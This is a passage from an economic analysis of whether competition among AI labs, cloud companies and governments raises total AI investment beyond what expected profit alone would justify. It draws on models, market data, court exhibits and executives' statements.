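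Rungcharoenkitkul then adds how companies finance the race, through borrowing and through the stakes they hold in one another from circular deals between labs, chip makers and hyperscalers. He sets the size of both from company accounts and published deals. In his cautious baseline, the companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, which is what would leave society best off after costs.

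The figure rises to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. This is probably because extra capacity then creates few new sales, so a company that expands mostly takes customers from the others. The range is wide because nobody knows well how much more AI people will buy as it gets cheaper.

The companies in the model also commit money early to get a head start. This makes the outcome depend on how productive AI turns out to be, and only a strong rise in productivity can sustain the boom. If revenue disappoints, companies with debts have to sell equipment, and AI chips and data centres have few other uses. When many companies sell at once, prices fall and everyone's losses deepen. In the model, therefore, a larger boom ends in a deeper bust, and the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely. One company's failure can also spread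 to others through the stakes and contracts that connect them, especially if a few companies hold most of these connections.

BIS economists use the same model to compare two outcomes for total investment of between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. In the first, AI brings in all the revenue the companies expected. In the second, it is half as productive, and some of the financing unwinds. In the model, the companies' combined surplus, meaning revenue minus investment and debt payments, shrinks as competition drives investment up, and in the second case it can fall below zero.

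The model supports the mobilization argument by showing how fear of missing one of the few top positions can draw in more capital than the technology justifies. It doesn't show that this fear explains actual spending, because Rungcharoenkitkul assumes a race and estimates its effects. The BIS report says only that the perception of a few eventual winners "may" be part of the reason for the spending. If the money disappears in a bust after a few years, the frontier may end up no further ahead than it would have with slower, steadier spending.

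### How quickly a model loses its customers

The models above have one race and one prize, but actual labs release new systems several times a year. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured what happens to the old ones. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from almost every lab and switch between them by changing one setting. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 labs between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is one trained model whose internal settings are fixed, so it doesn't get worse with age, and when it loses customers, it is usually because the alternatives have improved.

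Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's revenue share halves within twelve weeks after its first month, during which customers are still adopting it. A year later, the typical version has about 4 percent of its earlier share. Newer versions from other labs take roughly four fifths of the lost share, and the lab's own newer versions take between a tenth and a third. Price cuts explain almost none of the decline.

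How fast a frontier version loses share depends on what it is used for. In programming, which makes up half the traffic, its share halves in nine weeks. In role-play this takes about seven months, and in translation its share does not measurably decline.

A falling share doesn't have to mean falling revenue. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so versions still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than before. If the marketplace had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, the drop would have been 67 to 78 percent. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. The data exclude the labs' own consumer products and large companies with negotiated contracts, and those companies probably switch more slowly.

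With these limits, the study supports one part of the first premise, that a lab can lose its business quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading lab that stopped improving its models while others continued would lose market share at a rate of about 87 percent a year. If all commercial labs stopped together, each would still lose share to freely available models at about 41 percent a year. So more than half of the pressure on a leading lab comes from other commercial labs.

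One of their results fits poorly with Sequoia's spiral. When a competitor's model improves, a lab with less than about 68 percent of the market gains less from improving its own, because it has fewer customers to earn from. No version in the data had a share that large. A lab that falls behind has to improve to keep its customers, but each improvement earns it less than before. Similarly, in the contest model, a company facing very high spending by rivals cuts its own.

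### Whether the race invests too little

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether labs invest the right amount for society, and reached the opposite conclusion from Rungcharoenkitkul. When a lab improves its model, it takes profit from competitors. This pushes labs to invest too much, because the profit is a gain to the lab but not to society. The improvement also gives customers more value than they pay for, which pushes labs to invest too little, because they don't receive the whole benefit.

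The first effect is well known from growth theory, and Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites it as a reason an AI race can produce too much innovation.

In the main estimate of Zhang and colleagues, when a lab makes a small improvement in capability, the profit it takes from competitors is 0.74 times the benefit that customers get for free. Because customers gain more than competitors lose, labs invest too little, and society would value the improvement 17 percent more than the lab does. The ratio comes from market shares and equals (1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s), where s is a typical leading lab's share (27 percent) and s₀ is the share held by free and minor alternatives (19 percent). That gives 0.54/0.73.

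This formula always gives a number below one if anybody uses the alternatives, so the assumptions about pricing and demand determine the direction of the result before any data come in. Zhang and colleagues therefore also dropped the pricing assumption and tried other estimates of profit margins and customers' sensitivity to price. The ratio ranged from 0.15 to 0.89, still below one. That makes the conclusion more credible, but the comparison holds competitors' strategies fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that labs provoke each other into spending more.

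To include those reactions, they built a model in which labs decide when to release new versions and each release has a cost. In this model, a planner acting for society releases most often, competing labs less often, and a cartel of labs maximising their joint profit least often. This order held at every release cost for which the model had the kind of stable outcome they were looking for, though at some costs it had none.

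The cartel is the closest thing in the study to a single dominant lab, and its slower release schedule supports the mobilization argument, but only indirectly. A cartel that releases fewer versions could still train models at the same pace, and the frontier includes unreleased systems. The comparison also doesn't measure how much capital either arrangement would attract.

### Too much for society, or more than one lab would spend

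The two studies seem to contradict each other because they look at different things. Rungcharoenkitkul studies heavy investment in equipment by companies that hope to dominate a market, and includes the losses when debts go bad. Zhang and colleagues study small improvements to models that customers are already buying, and leave out debt and any extra reward for dominating the market. Labs could be improving their models too little while the companies behind them build too many data centres.

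The mobilization argument depends on competing labs investing more than a single lab would, not on either study being right about what is best for society. Suppose the best amount for society is $100 billion and a single lab would invest $50 billion. Competing labs would enlarge the pool whether they invested $80 billion, which is too little, or $150 billion, which is too much. A monopolist may well invest less than is best for society, because it doesn't receive all the benefits its customers get and has no competitors whose profits it could take.

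The effect of rivalry depends heavily on how much a lone lab would invest. In Rungcharoenkitkul's baseline, competing labs together invest one and a half times the efficient amount. If a lone lab would invest the efficient amount, a leading lab with a third of the competitive total would have half as much behind its system. At his upper estimate of three times the efficient amount, the two would be equal. Under the baseline, and without any learning between labs, rivalry would put more behind the best system only if the lone lab invested less than half the efficient amount. Sequoia's patient builder might hold back that far, but a lab that expected large revenues soon would have less reason to wait.

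## The case that expected profit draws the money

If expected profit draws the money, a single lab could have raised the same amount by showing investors the forecasts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show them now. Its case might even be stronger, since it would have all the customers and could set its own prices. Rivalry would then affect which companies get the money but not the total.

### What the spending implies about expectations

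Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backwards from planned spending to the productivity gain that would justify it. They study Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow along with their spending. If the companies act sensibly, their spending shows how much more productive they think AI has become.

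In the model, the AI sector's output depends on its capital, K, and its productivity, z. Companies keep adding chips and data centres until the last dollar's worth earns 40 cents a year. That is just enough to cover the 15 percent return that investors require and the 25 percent of its value that the equipment loses. In symbols, they stop when ⅓(z/K)^(2/3) = 0.15 + 0.25. Only the ratio of z to K matters here, so if productivity doubles, companies want twice as much capital. The rest is arithmetic:

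1. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If this only made up for the quarter of its value that their equipment loses each year, the equipment was worth $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion, counting forecasts for 2026 and estimates for 2027.
3. This money has to cover one year's depreciation on the old equipment, an expansion to g times the old stock, and three years' depreciation on the larger stock. So 2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (g − 1) + 0.75g).
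4. Solving for g gives about 2.7.

The companies are therefore spending as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive. They would only break even at that level, so if they expect more than the required return, they must believe in a larger gain.

The 15 percent return doesn't affect the result because it applies both before and after the jump. The 2027 estimate of $1,090 billion matters more, and no company has given formal guidance for that year. If the five companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, the factor would be about 2.4. It would be about 2.2 if the equipment lost 15 percent of its value a year instead of 25 percent.

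A 2.7-fold gain adds only about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, because the AI sector starts at about 3 percent of the economy. Wachter and Wachter then include two more possible gains of the same size, in 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 8% | 5.4% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 19.7% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58.2% |

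Only the first row follows from the investment data. The other two depend on an assumed 50 percent chance of a jump each year, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty.

### A calculation without rivals

In this model, the five companies act as one sector that maximises its own value, much like the single lab in the expected-profit view, and none reacts to another. The spending therefore makes sense without rivalry, provided the companies expect a gain of that size.

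The calculation can't show that the companies believe in such a productivity gain, because it treats every dollar spent as evidence that they expect one, whatever the reason for spending it. If fear of rivals accounted for half of the $2,452 billion, the remaining half would imply a factor of only 1.6, not 2.7. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that in a winner-take-all race, companies may each build for a market share that they can't all win, which would make 2.7 too high. They also note that companies protecting a monopoly would invest less for any given gain, which would make the estimate too low.

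As a check, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factors range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which started from a much smaller base. The check doesn't remove rivalry from the result. The formula is linear, so the five factors must average 2.7 when weighted by 2022 spending, and each company's total still includes anything it spent out of fear of the others.

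GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, gives a much larger estimate. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in GATE's simulations, the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. GATE leaves out market power and imperfect competition, so its estimate doesn't depend on a race between investors. The estimate is about 60 times what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent that year, and Potlogea and Ho say they can't fully explain the gap. GATE shows that a large enough payoff could justify enormous spending by a lone investor, but it can't explain the actual level of spending.

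### Revenue, orders and predictable returns

Customer spending is better evidence that companies expect a profit. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

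Anthropic needed more computing power than it had secured in advance, so in the same quarter it bought $5 billion worth on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. A lab that doubted its future sales would have little reason to pay the higher price, although some of this computing power may have gone to research.

Cloud companies also have large orders still to fill. Wachter and Wachter report backlogs of $460 billion at Google Cloud, $627 billion at Microsoft and $553 billion at Oracle, based on company filings from early 2026. Oracle's customers with large AI contracts mostly pay for the chips in advance or supply their own, so they share the risk. These backlogs are evidence of demand but not necessarily of a shortage, because some of the orders are for delivery years from now.

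Labs can also predict part of what a larger training run will achieve. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the computing power used to train it grows. A tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by about 11 percent. A lab can therefore train small models, extend the curve and estimate a much larger model's error before paying to train it. This makes a billion-dollar training run easier to justify than most research, though the lab can't use the curve to predict sales.

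The same curve limits how much a profit-seeking lab will spend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that returns are "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in spending yields roughly the same improvement. Going from $10 billion to $100 billion would help about as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion, but would cost ten times as much. A lab that already spends $50 billion a year on training might therefore earn more by using the next $20 billion to serve customers or hire engineers.

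Amodei also said that Anthropic has to commit to buying computing power a year or two ahead, based on a revenue forecast. If it bought $1 trillion of computing power a year and revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, so it plans for slower growth than it thinks possible. When Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion a year was much better than buying $300 billion, Patel answered, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei conceded that there was some benefit but again raised the risk of bankruptcy. By his account, Anthropic limits its spending based more on its own forecast than on what rivals spend. Other companies may decide differently, because he also said that some of them don't seem to understand the risks they are taking.

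### Why so many companies invest at once

Expected profit may explain why AI attracts money, but not why several companies build at the same time and ahead of proven demand. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly to computing power and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment.

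Building data centres before customers commit is weak evidence of rivalry, however. They take a year or two to build, so a company without rivals would also have to start early. Companies can also act at the same time without fearing each other, since they all read the same news about what AI can do. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) notes that Apple has stayed out of the rush. Expected profit can explain this, because Apple doesn't run a large cloud business with orders to fill. Rivalry can explain it too, because chatbots threaten Apple's phone sales less than they threaten Google's search engine.

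Overlapping forecasts are harder to reconcile with the expected-profit view. Suppose five companies correctly forecast a market of $500 billion a year, and each expects to win 30 percent of it. Together they build enough capacity for $750 billion of sales, while a lone company with the same forecast would build enough for $500 billion.

Rivalry also affects what counts as profit. Patel pointed out to Amodei that a lab that stopped training new models would keep its margins for only about two months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly reads the company's October filing as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help to improve itself. Much of the profit from a new model therefore comes from avoiding a loss that a lone lab would not face. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, also consider cloud companies' spending partly defensive,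 since it may bring in new income or only preserve a company's position.

### Competition also lowers profits

Defenders of the expected-profit view can reply that rivals make AI a worse investment. Amodei said that a newcomer with $100 billion to spend would reduce everyone's margins. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may be the cause. The reduction was small compared with the $5.4 billion by which revenue still grew.

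Competition can raise total spending even as it lowers each company's profit. Amodei expects three or four large labs to survive and compares them to companies in a Cournot model, where each chooses how much to produce knowing that more output lowers the price. Suppose a lone company would spend $200 billion on capacity and make $100 billion in profit. With straight-line demand and constant costs, three identical companies in the same market would each spend $100 billion and make $25 billion. Total spending rises by half, even though the model includes no fear of losing a race. The lone company builds less than the three combined because limiting capacity keeps its prices high. This weakens the claim that one company with the same forecast would have built just as much. But each of the three has only half the capacity that the lone company would have had.

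That example leaves out the cost of training a model. If training costs $50 billion, the lone company can pay for it out of its $100 billion profit, but each of the three would lose $25 billion. Investors who expected this would back only one lab. If training costs $20 billion, all three can afford it, and together they spend $60 billion. Each model still gets the $20 billion the lone company would have spent, so the extra $40 billion advances the frontier only if the labs try different things or learn from one another.

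### How to tell the two causes apart

Total spending doesn't show whether companies invest because they fear their rivals or because they expect a profit. The timing of changes in a company's spending plans might, in cases where only its customer orders have changed, or only its rivals' plans.

| What happens | If expected profit explains spending | If rivalry explains spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
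| A company's orders rise, but rivals' plans stay the same | It spends more | It changes little |
| A rival expands, but the company's own orders and forecasts stay the same | It changes little | It spends more |
| A rival's better model takes some of its customers | It spends less | It spends more to catch up |

The third case gives the clearest contrast because the two predictions are opposite. An increase in spending would be strong evidence of rivalry, but a cut would be weaker evidence against it, since companies in the contest model also cut spending when rivals spend heavily enough.

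Companies can also learn about demand from their rivals' plans. If Microsoft expands, Amazon may conclude that Microsoft has seen demand that Amazon missed, and raise its own forecast. Amazon would then be following Microsoft because it expects to profit. Internal documents could show whether Amazon expanded for this reason or to keep up with a rival. So could Amazon's response to an expansion that reveals little about demand, such as one funded by a gift from a single rich backer. If Amazon matched that expansion too, it would more likely be trying to keep up.

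Orders have a similar problem. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how some come from labs that spend a hyperscaler's investment on its own cloud. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to secure up to five gigawatts' worth of Amazon's chips. If Amazon invested in Anthropic because it feared that Microsoft and OpenAI would pull ahead, those orders look like customer demand but result from rivalry. A fair test would therefore count orders from labs that a cloud company has funded separately from its other orders.

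## Did fear of rivals cause companies and investors to spend?

Lawsuits have made public hundreds of emails and memos that people at Microsoft and OpenAI wrote before anyone knew whether their spending would pay off. These are better evidence of motive than later recollections, but lawyers chose which ones to file. Elon Musk's side selected the latest batch to support his lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GeekWire, a technology news site whose reporter read more than 200 of the documents. OpenAI has published its own selection in reply.

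### Microsoft's first billion

In August 2017 Microsoft turned down a request from OpenAI, then a nonprofit, for computing power to train an AI that could beat professional players of the video game Dota 2. OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman put the cost at about $300 million at list prices. Jason Zander, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, told chief executive Satya Nadella that the deal would need to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue to make sense, according to Windows Central. OpenAI went to Google instead.

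A few months later, fear of a competitor wasn't enough to change Microsoft's mind. OpenAI seemed to be talking to Amazon, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, warned that OpenAI might leave and disparage Azure when it did. But he doubted that preventing this was worth what OpenAI was asking for.

On 12 June 2019, Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI*, in which he wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss the AI work at Google and OpenAI (Scott, 2019). Comparing Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's had made him "very, very worried." Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, a Google language model, because its computers weren't up to the task. Google had built BERT at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. One measure of how well Google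 Search answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points. Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind.

Nadella replied the same day, copying Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He wrote that it was a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this." That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion for OpenAI. In a memo that GeekWire describes from the trial exhibits, they warned that Google had pulled ahead and that building a program without OpenAI would be slow and risky. Microsoft announced the investment in July.

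So Microsoft spent more because it was falling behind, as the rivalry explanation predicts. But more than Google's lead had changed since 2017. OpenAI had created a for-profit arm, so Microsoft could now buy a stake in it, along with exclusive rights to host its work and a licence to sell its technology. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, most of the money would come from Azure revenue. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had also come to see OpenAI's language models as the most promising line of research. Google's results supported that view, so they probably raised both Microsoft's estimate of AI's value and its fear of missing out.

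It is less clear how much the deal added to total spending on AI. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, and if he had prevailed, some of the money would have gone into the field anyway. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could build only one supercomputer, and that giving it to OpenAI left less computing power for the company's own AI researchers. That part of the investment moved resources from one AI group to another, as the zero-sum view would predict. But most of Microsoft's OpenAI-related spending can't have come from its existing AI teams' budgets. Scott had described the company's core deep-learning teams as very small, and a Microsoft executive testified that total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026.

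The documents on the later rounds contain more about profit. In 2022 Altman told employees that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to reach $100 million in revenue before it invested as much as $10 billion more. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times the money. A company that believed this forecast would have had reason to invest even without competitors. Nadella still worried that Microsoft would lose its position to OpenAI, its own partner. In April 2022 he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software in its personal computers and then lost control of the market.

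### The backer who gave up

Fear of Google was enough to start a competitor, OpenAI, but donations covered only a small part of what its founders soon thought they needed. Elon Musk testified that he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 because he didn't want companies like Google to have sole control of AI. OpenAI announced at the time that he might eventually donate as much as $1 billion. He gave $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI, reported that other donors gave more than $90 million.

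In emails published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, guessed in July 2017 that Google's main AI research group had about 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. In February 2018 Musk argued that OpenAI could hope to compete with Google only as part of Tesla, his car company, and that even then the odds were small. He left OpenAI that month, and in December he wrote to the remaining founders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

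This is how companies behave in the contest model when a competitor spends heavily. Once Google's spending had made the race expensive enough, the best response for someone with limited money was to stop. But Google may not have been the main reason Musk stopped. OpenAI says he did so because it refused to give him full control, while Musk says he lost confidence in its leaders. The trial did not settle the question, because the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*).

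In dollars, competition attracted more than it deterred. Microsoft's first investment was about 26 times what Musk had donated, and Musk returned in 2023 with a new company, xAI. But this comparison understates the money lost when Musk left if he would otherwise have given the rest of the $1 billion or brought in Tesla's revenue. It also omits anyone who saw Google's lead and never invested, because decisions not to invest are rarely documented.

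Some of OpenAI's demand for money came from the research itself rather than the race. Sutskever testified that progress in AI requires a big computer, and in 2017 he had told Musk that running big experiments quickly accounted for 95 percent of progress. A lab without rivals would also have discovered this, but it could have waited for cheaper chips. OpenAI's founders measured what they needed against Google. Altman was still doing so in October 2020, when he wrote that OpenAI could not match DeepMind without "many billions of dollars," according to Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes court exhibits.

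### What executives tell shareholders

Executives have given similar reasons in public. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He also said that Google could use any excess capacity elsewhere in its business, which makes overbuilding cheap whether or not anyone else is building. People often quote his comparison of the risks as an admission that fear drives the spending, but it may partly reflect this low cost of overbuilding.

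Executives' statements to shareholders are weaker evidence than the emails because executives make them to justify their spending. They also tend to be vague about whether a company that invested less might lose its position to a competitor or just turn away customers. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that heavy investment would give Meta a strategic advantage over time, while Nadella said that Microsoft was short of capacity to serve its customers (The Irish Times, *Microsoft, Meta defend hefty AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world*, 2025). Both were answering the same doubts from investors that week, but Zuckerberg's reason fits the mobilization argument and Nadella's fits the expected-profit view.

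Some speakers also have products to sell. In September 2026, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, urged them to "run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

Decisions that have a downside for the executive making them are more informative. In October 2026 Alphabet reported that it had spent $51.4 billion on capital goods in one quarter and that it had spent $9 billion more cash than it took in. Its shares fell by as much as 13 percent, according to *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026). Alphabet's plan for the year was still about $20 billion higher than in January. Its managers evidently believe in the spending and aren't just trying to please shareholders. But Google Cloud's revenue had also doubled, which gave them a reason to spend that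 didn't involve rivals.

### Spending plans around three shocks

Another approach is to look at what companies planned to spend before and after a sudden change in the race.

| Shock | Plans before | Plans after | What else changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Meta: $34–37 billion for 2023 | Meta: $30–33 billion for 2023 | Higher interest rates, weak advertising, layoffs |
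| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Meta: $60–65 billion for 2025 | Meta: $60–65 billion for 2025 | A rival's $500 billion data-centre plan |
| Call to slow down, September 2026 | Microsoft: $175 billion for 2026 | Microsoft: $170 billion for 2026 | Late deliveries from suppliers |

ChatGPT's release is the usual starting date for the race. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds that spending at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft shifted upwards from 2023. But the rise was not immediate at Meta, which cut its 2023 spending plan two months after the release and spent less that year than in 2022. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI less than two months after the release, but the two companies had started negotiating the previous summer, so the release did not prompt the talks.

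We also can't use ChatGPT's launch to separate the effect of rivalry from that of expected profit, because the launch changed both. It gave Google a popular competitor and showed companies and investors that people wanted chatbots. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people for lack of capacity.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) found that Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between 24 and 27 January as investors concluded that labs would need fewer chips. Meta's shares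 rose 1.9 percent.

The companies kept their plans. Meta had announced its $60–65 billion spending plan a few days before the share prices fell and repeated it afterwards, according to MarketBeat (2025). RCR Wireless' *AI infrastructure investment updates from Microsoft, Meta* reports that Microsoft had spent $22.6 billion in the latest quarter and expected to spend similar amounts in each of the next two. Pressure to spend more because of a new competitor may have been cancelled out by the prospect of cheaper AI, or the plans may have been too far along to change in a week. Meta spent $72.2 billion in 2025, but DeepSeek was only one possible reason. Another was Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had announced the day after R1's release.

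Taboga compares R1 with Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 was also close to the frontier, but it wasn't nearly as cheap as R1. Running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29 percent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it added a competitor without much changing how many chips AI needs. If investors thought that rivalry drives spending on chips, semiconductor shares should have risen, but they fell 5.8 percent. The comparison is rough because investors were already marking down chip makers that week and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again.

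AI stocks fell in September 2026 after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI developers to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, a call that Musk and Altman supported. On the following Monday, shares in the memory chip maker SK Hynix fell more than 6 percent and shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10 percent, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index lost 1 percent.

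Investors apparently thought that a slowdown would reduce spending on chips. But they may not have thought that rivalry caused that spending, because a slowdown would also delay new products and their revenue. The CNBC report mentions their concern that a slowdown would limit AI adoption. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) expected the effect to be brief because demand for chips and power still exceeded supply.

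Spending plans barely changed. Microsoft's was $5 billion lower in October, which the company attributed to late deliveries. The four largest spenders' plans totaled $720–740 billion at the end of October, up from the $610–665 billion that Dubach (2026) counted in March in *AI Capex Arms Race*, although some of that increase probably came before September. This is weak evidence against the mobilization argument, because nobody had agreed to the slower race that three executives had asked for, so each company still had the same rivals. Most of the year's chips and buildings were also already on order.

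### Do companies follow each other's investment?

Companies in the same industry tend to invest at the same time, and economists have tried to find out whether they influence each other or just react to the same news. Bustamante and Frésard (2017), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, studied more than 6,000 listed American companies from 1996 to 2011.

Bustamante and Frésard needed changes in one company's investment that were unrelated to what its competitor already knew. If a furniture maker in Austin and another in Boston both invest more, they may both have noticed that people are buying furniture. So the researchers looked at Boston companies in unrelated businesses, such as footwear and optical equipment. When those companies invest more, the Boston furniture maker tends to do so too, probably because local businesses share information. The Austin company can't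 see that information directly, so if it also invests more, it is probably responding to its competitor in Boston.

One study found that a company raises its investment by 10 percent of its average level when its competitors' investment rises by one standard deviation, a fairly large but not unusual change. As a check, the researchers replaced each competitor 1,000 times with a random company from the same city in a different business, and the effect disappeared.

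This supports the idea that investment spreads between competitors, but Bustamante and Frésard attribute it to learning and not to fear. In their model, the price that company A can charge is

p = α − γK_A − θK_B + ε,

where K_A and K_B are the two companies' capacities, ε is demand that neither knows in advance, and α, γ and θ are positive constants. If company B builds more, the θK_B term lowers A's price, which is a reason for A to build less. But B's decision also suggests to A that B expects high demand, which is a reason to build more. The positive response they found means that the second effect is usually larger. As the model predicts, the response is stronger among smaller companies and those with less precise information of their own.

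That makes the result hard to apply to Amazon or Microsoft, which are very large and can see their own customers' orders. The study also ends long before the AI boom, and its model includes no reward for being first. If the cloud companies follow each other mainly because they learn about demand from each other's plans, the extra investment still depends on having several companies. But a truce would not necessarily stop it, because each company would still learn from the others' plans.

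Studies of AI spending have not isolated the effect of fear of rivals. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares listed companies by their "AI beta," a measure of how exposed they are to AI. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had about 9.6 percent higher capital expenditure, after adjusting for the previous year's spending, industry and other characteristics. They may have spent more because AI could take business from them or because it could bring them more customers, and the comparison does not include what their rivals spent.

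### Could the challengers' backers have funded the leader?

Anthropic announced two funding rounds in 2025 totaling $16.5 billion, while OpenAI announced one of $40 billion. The amounts were larger in early 2026, when xAI announced $20 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and OpenAI $110 billion. The money raised by Anthropic and xAI added to total investment in frontier AI only to the extent that their investors would not otherwise have put it into another frontier AI company.

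Ordinary investors in Anthropic could have backed OpenAI instead. In October 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked its investors not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. Investors who agreed had to choose between OpenAI and those rivals, so at least some of the money that reached Anthropic would probably otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

Amazon had less choice when it first backed Anthropic in 2023. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, held approval rights over OpenAI's major decisions, and at one point had supplied 98 percent of the capital in its for-profit arm. Amazon could perhaps have bought a small stake in OpenAI, but it would not have gained OpenAI as a cloud customer, which was much of what it wanted from an AI lab. Without Anthropic, Amazon might have spent the money on its own models or outside AI, and it probably would not have put all of it into OpenAI.

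Later events support this. Taboga notes that Amazon became an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic as Microsoft loosened its hold on OpenAI. In 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Alphabet has also invested in Anthropic while running a frontier lab of its own. These companies backed more than one lab when they could, instead of moving all their money to one. Some of the money returns to them as payment for computing power, so the sums overstate how much new money the labs received.

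Cloud companies were competing for OpenAI before it had any serious independent rival, so Amazon's investments in two labs don't prove that there have to be two. In 2016 Amazon was providing OpenAI with $50 million of computing power for $10 million, and Microsoft won it over by offering $50 million of computing power over three years. A single dominant lab that stayed independent could have kept getting cloud companies to bid against each other. It would have lost that advantage by signing an exclusive deal with one of them, as OpenAI did in 2019, or by belonging to a company that already owned a cloud, such as Google.

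## Does rivalry between states add money?

Governments also describe AI as a race, usually between the United States and China. They respond by spending public money, steering state-owned investment funds towards AI, speeding up permits and power connections for private builders, and restricting what rivals can buy. Only public spending and state-owned funds put government money into AI. Faster permits help companies spend their own money sooner. Announcements often combine several of these measures, so a programme's headline figure rarely shows how much a government has paid.

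### Stargate

When OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank launched Stargate in January 2025, they planned to spend $500 billion in the United States over four years, including $100 billion "immediately." According to SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the project would secure American leadership in AI. The trade publication DCD reported that President Trump named China as a competitor at the White House launch and promised emergency declarations to help the companies produce their own electricity.

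The American government provided none of the initial equity, which came from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, a state-backed investment company from Abu Dhabi. Some construction had also begun before the announcement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) dates the start of work at the main site, in Abilene, Texas, to the second quarter of 2024.

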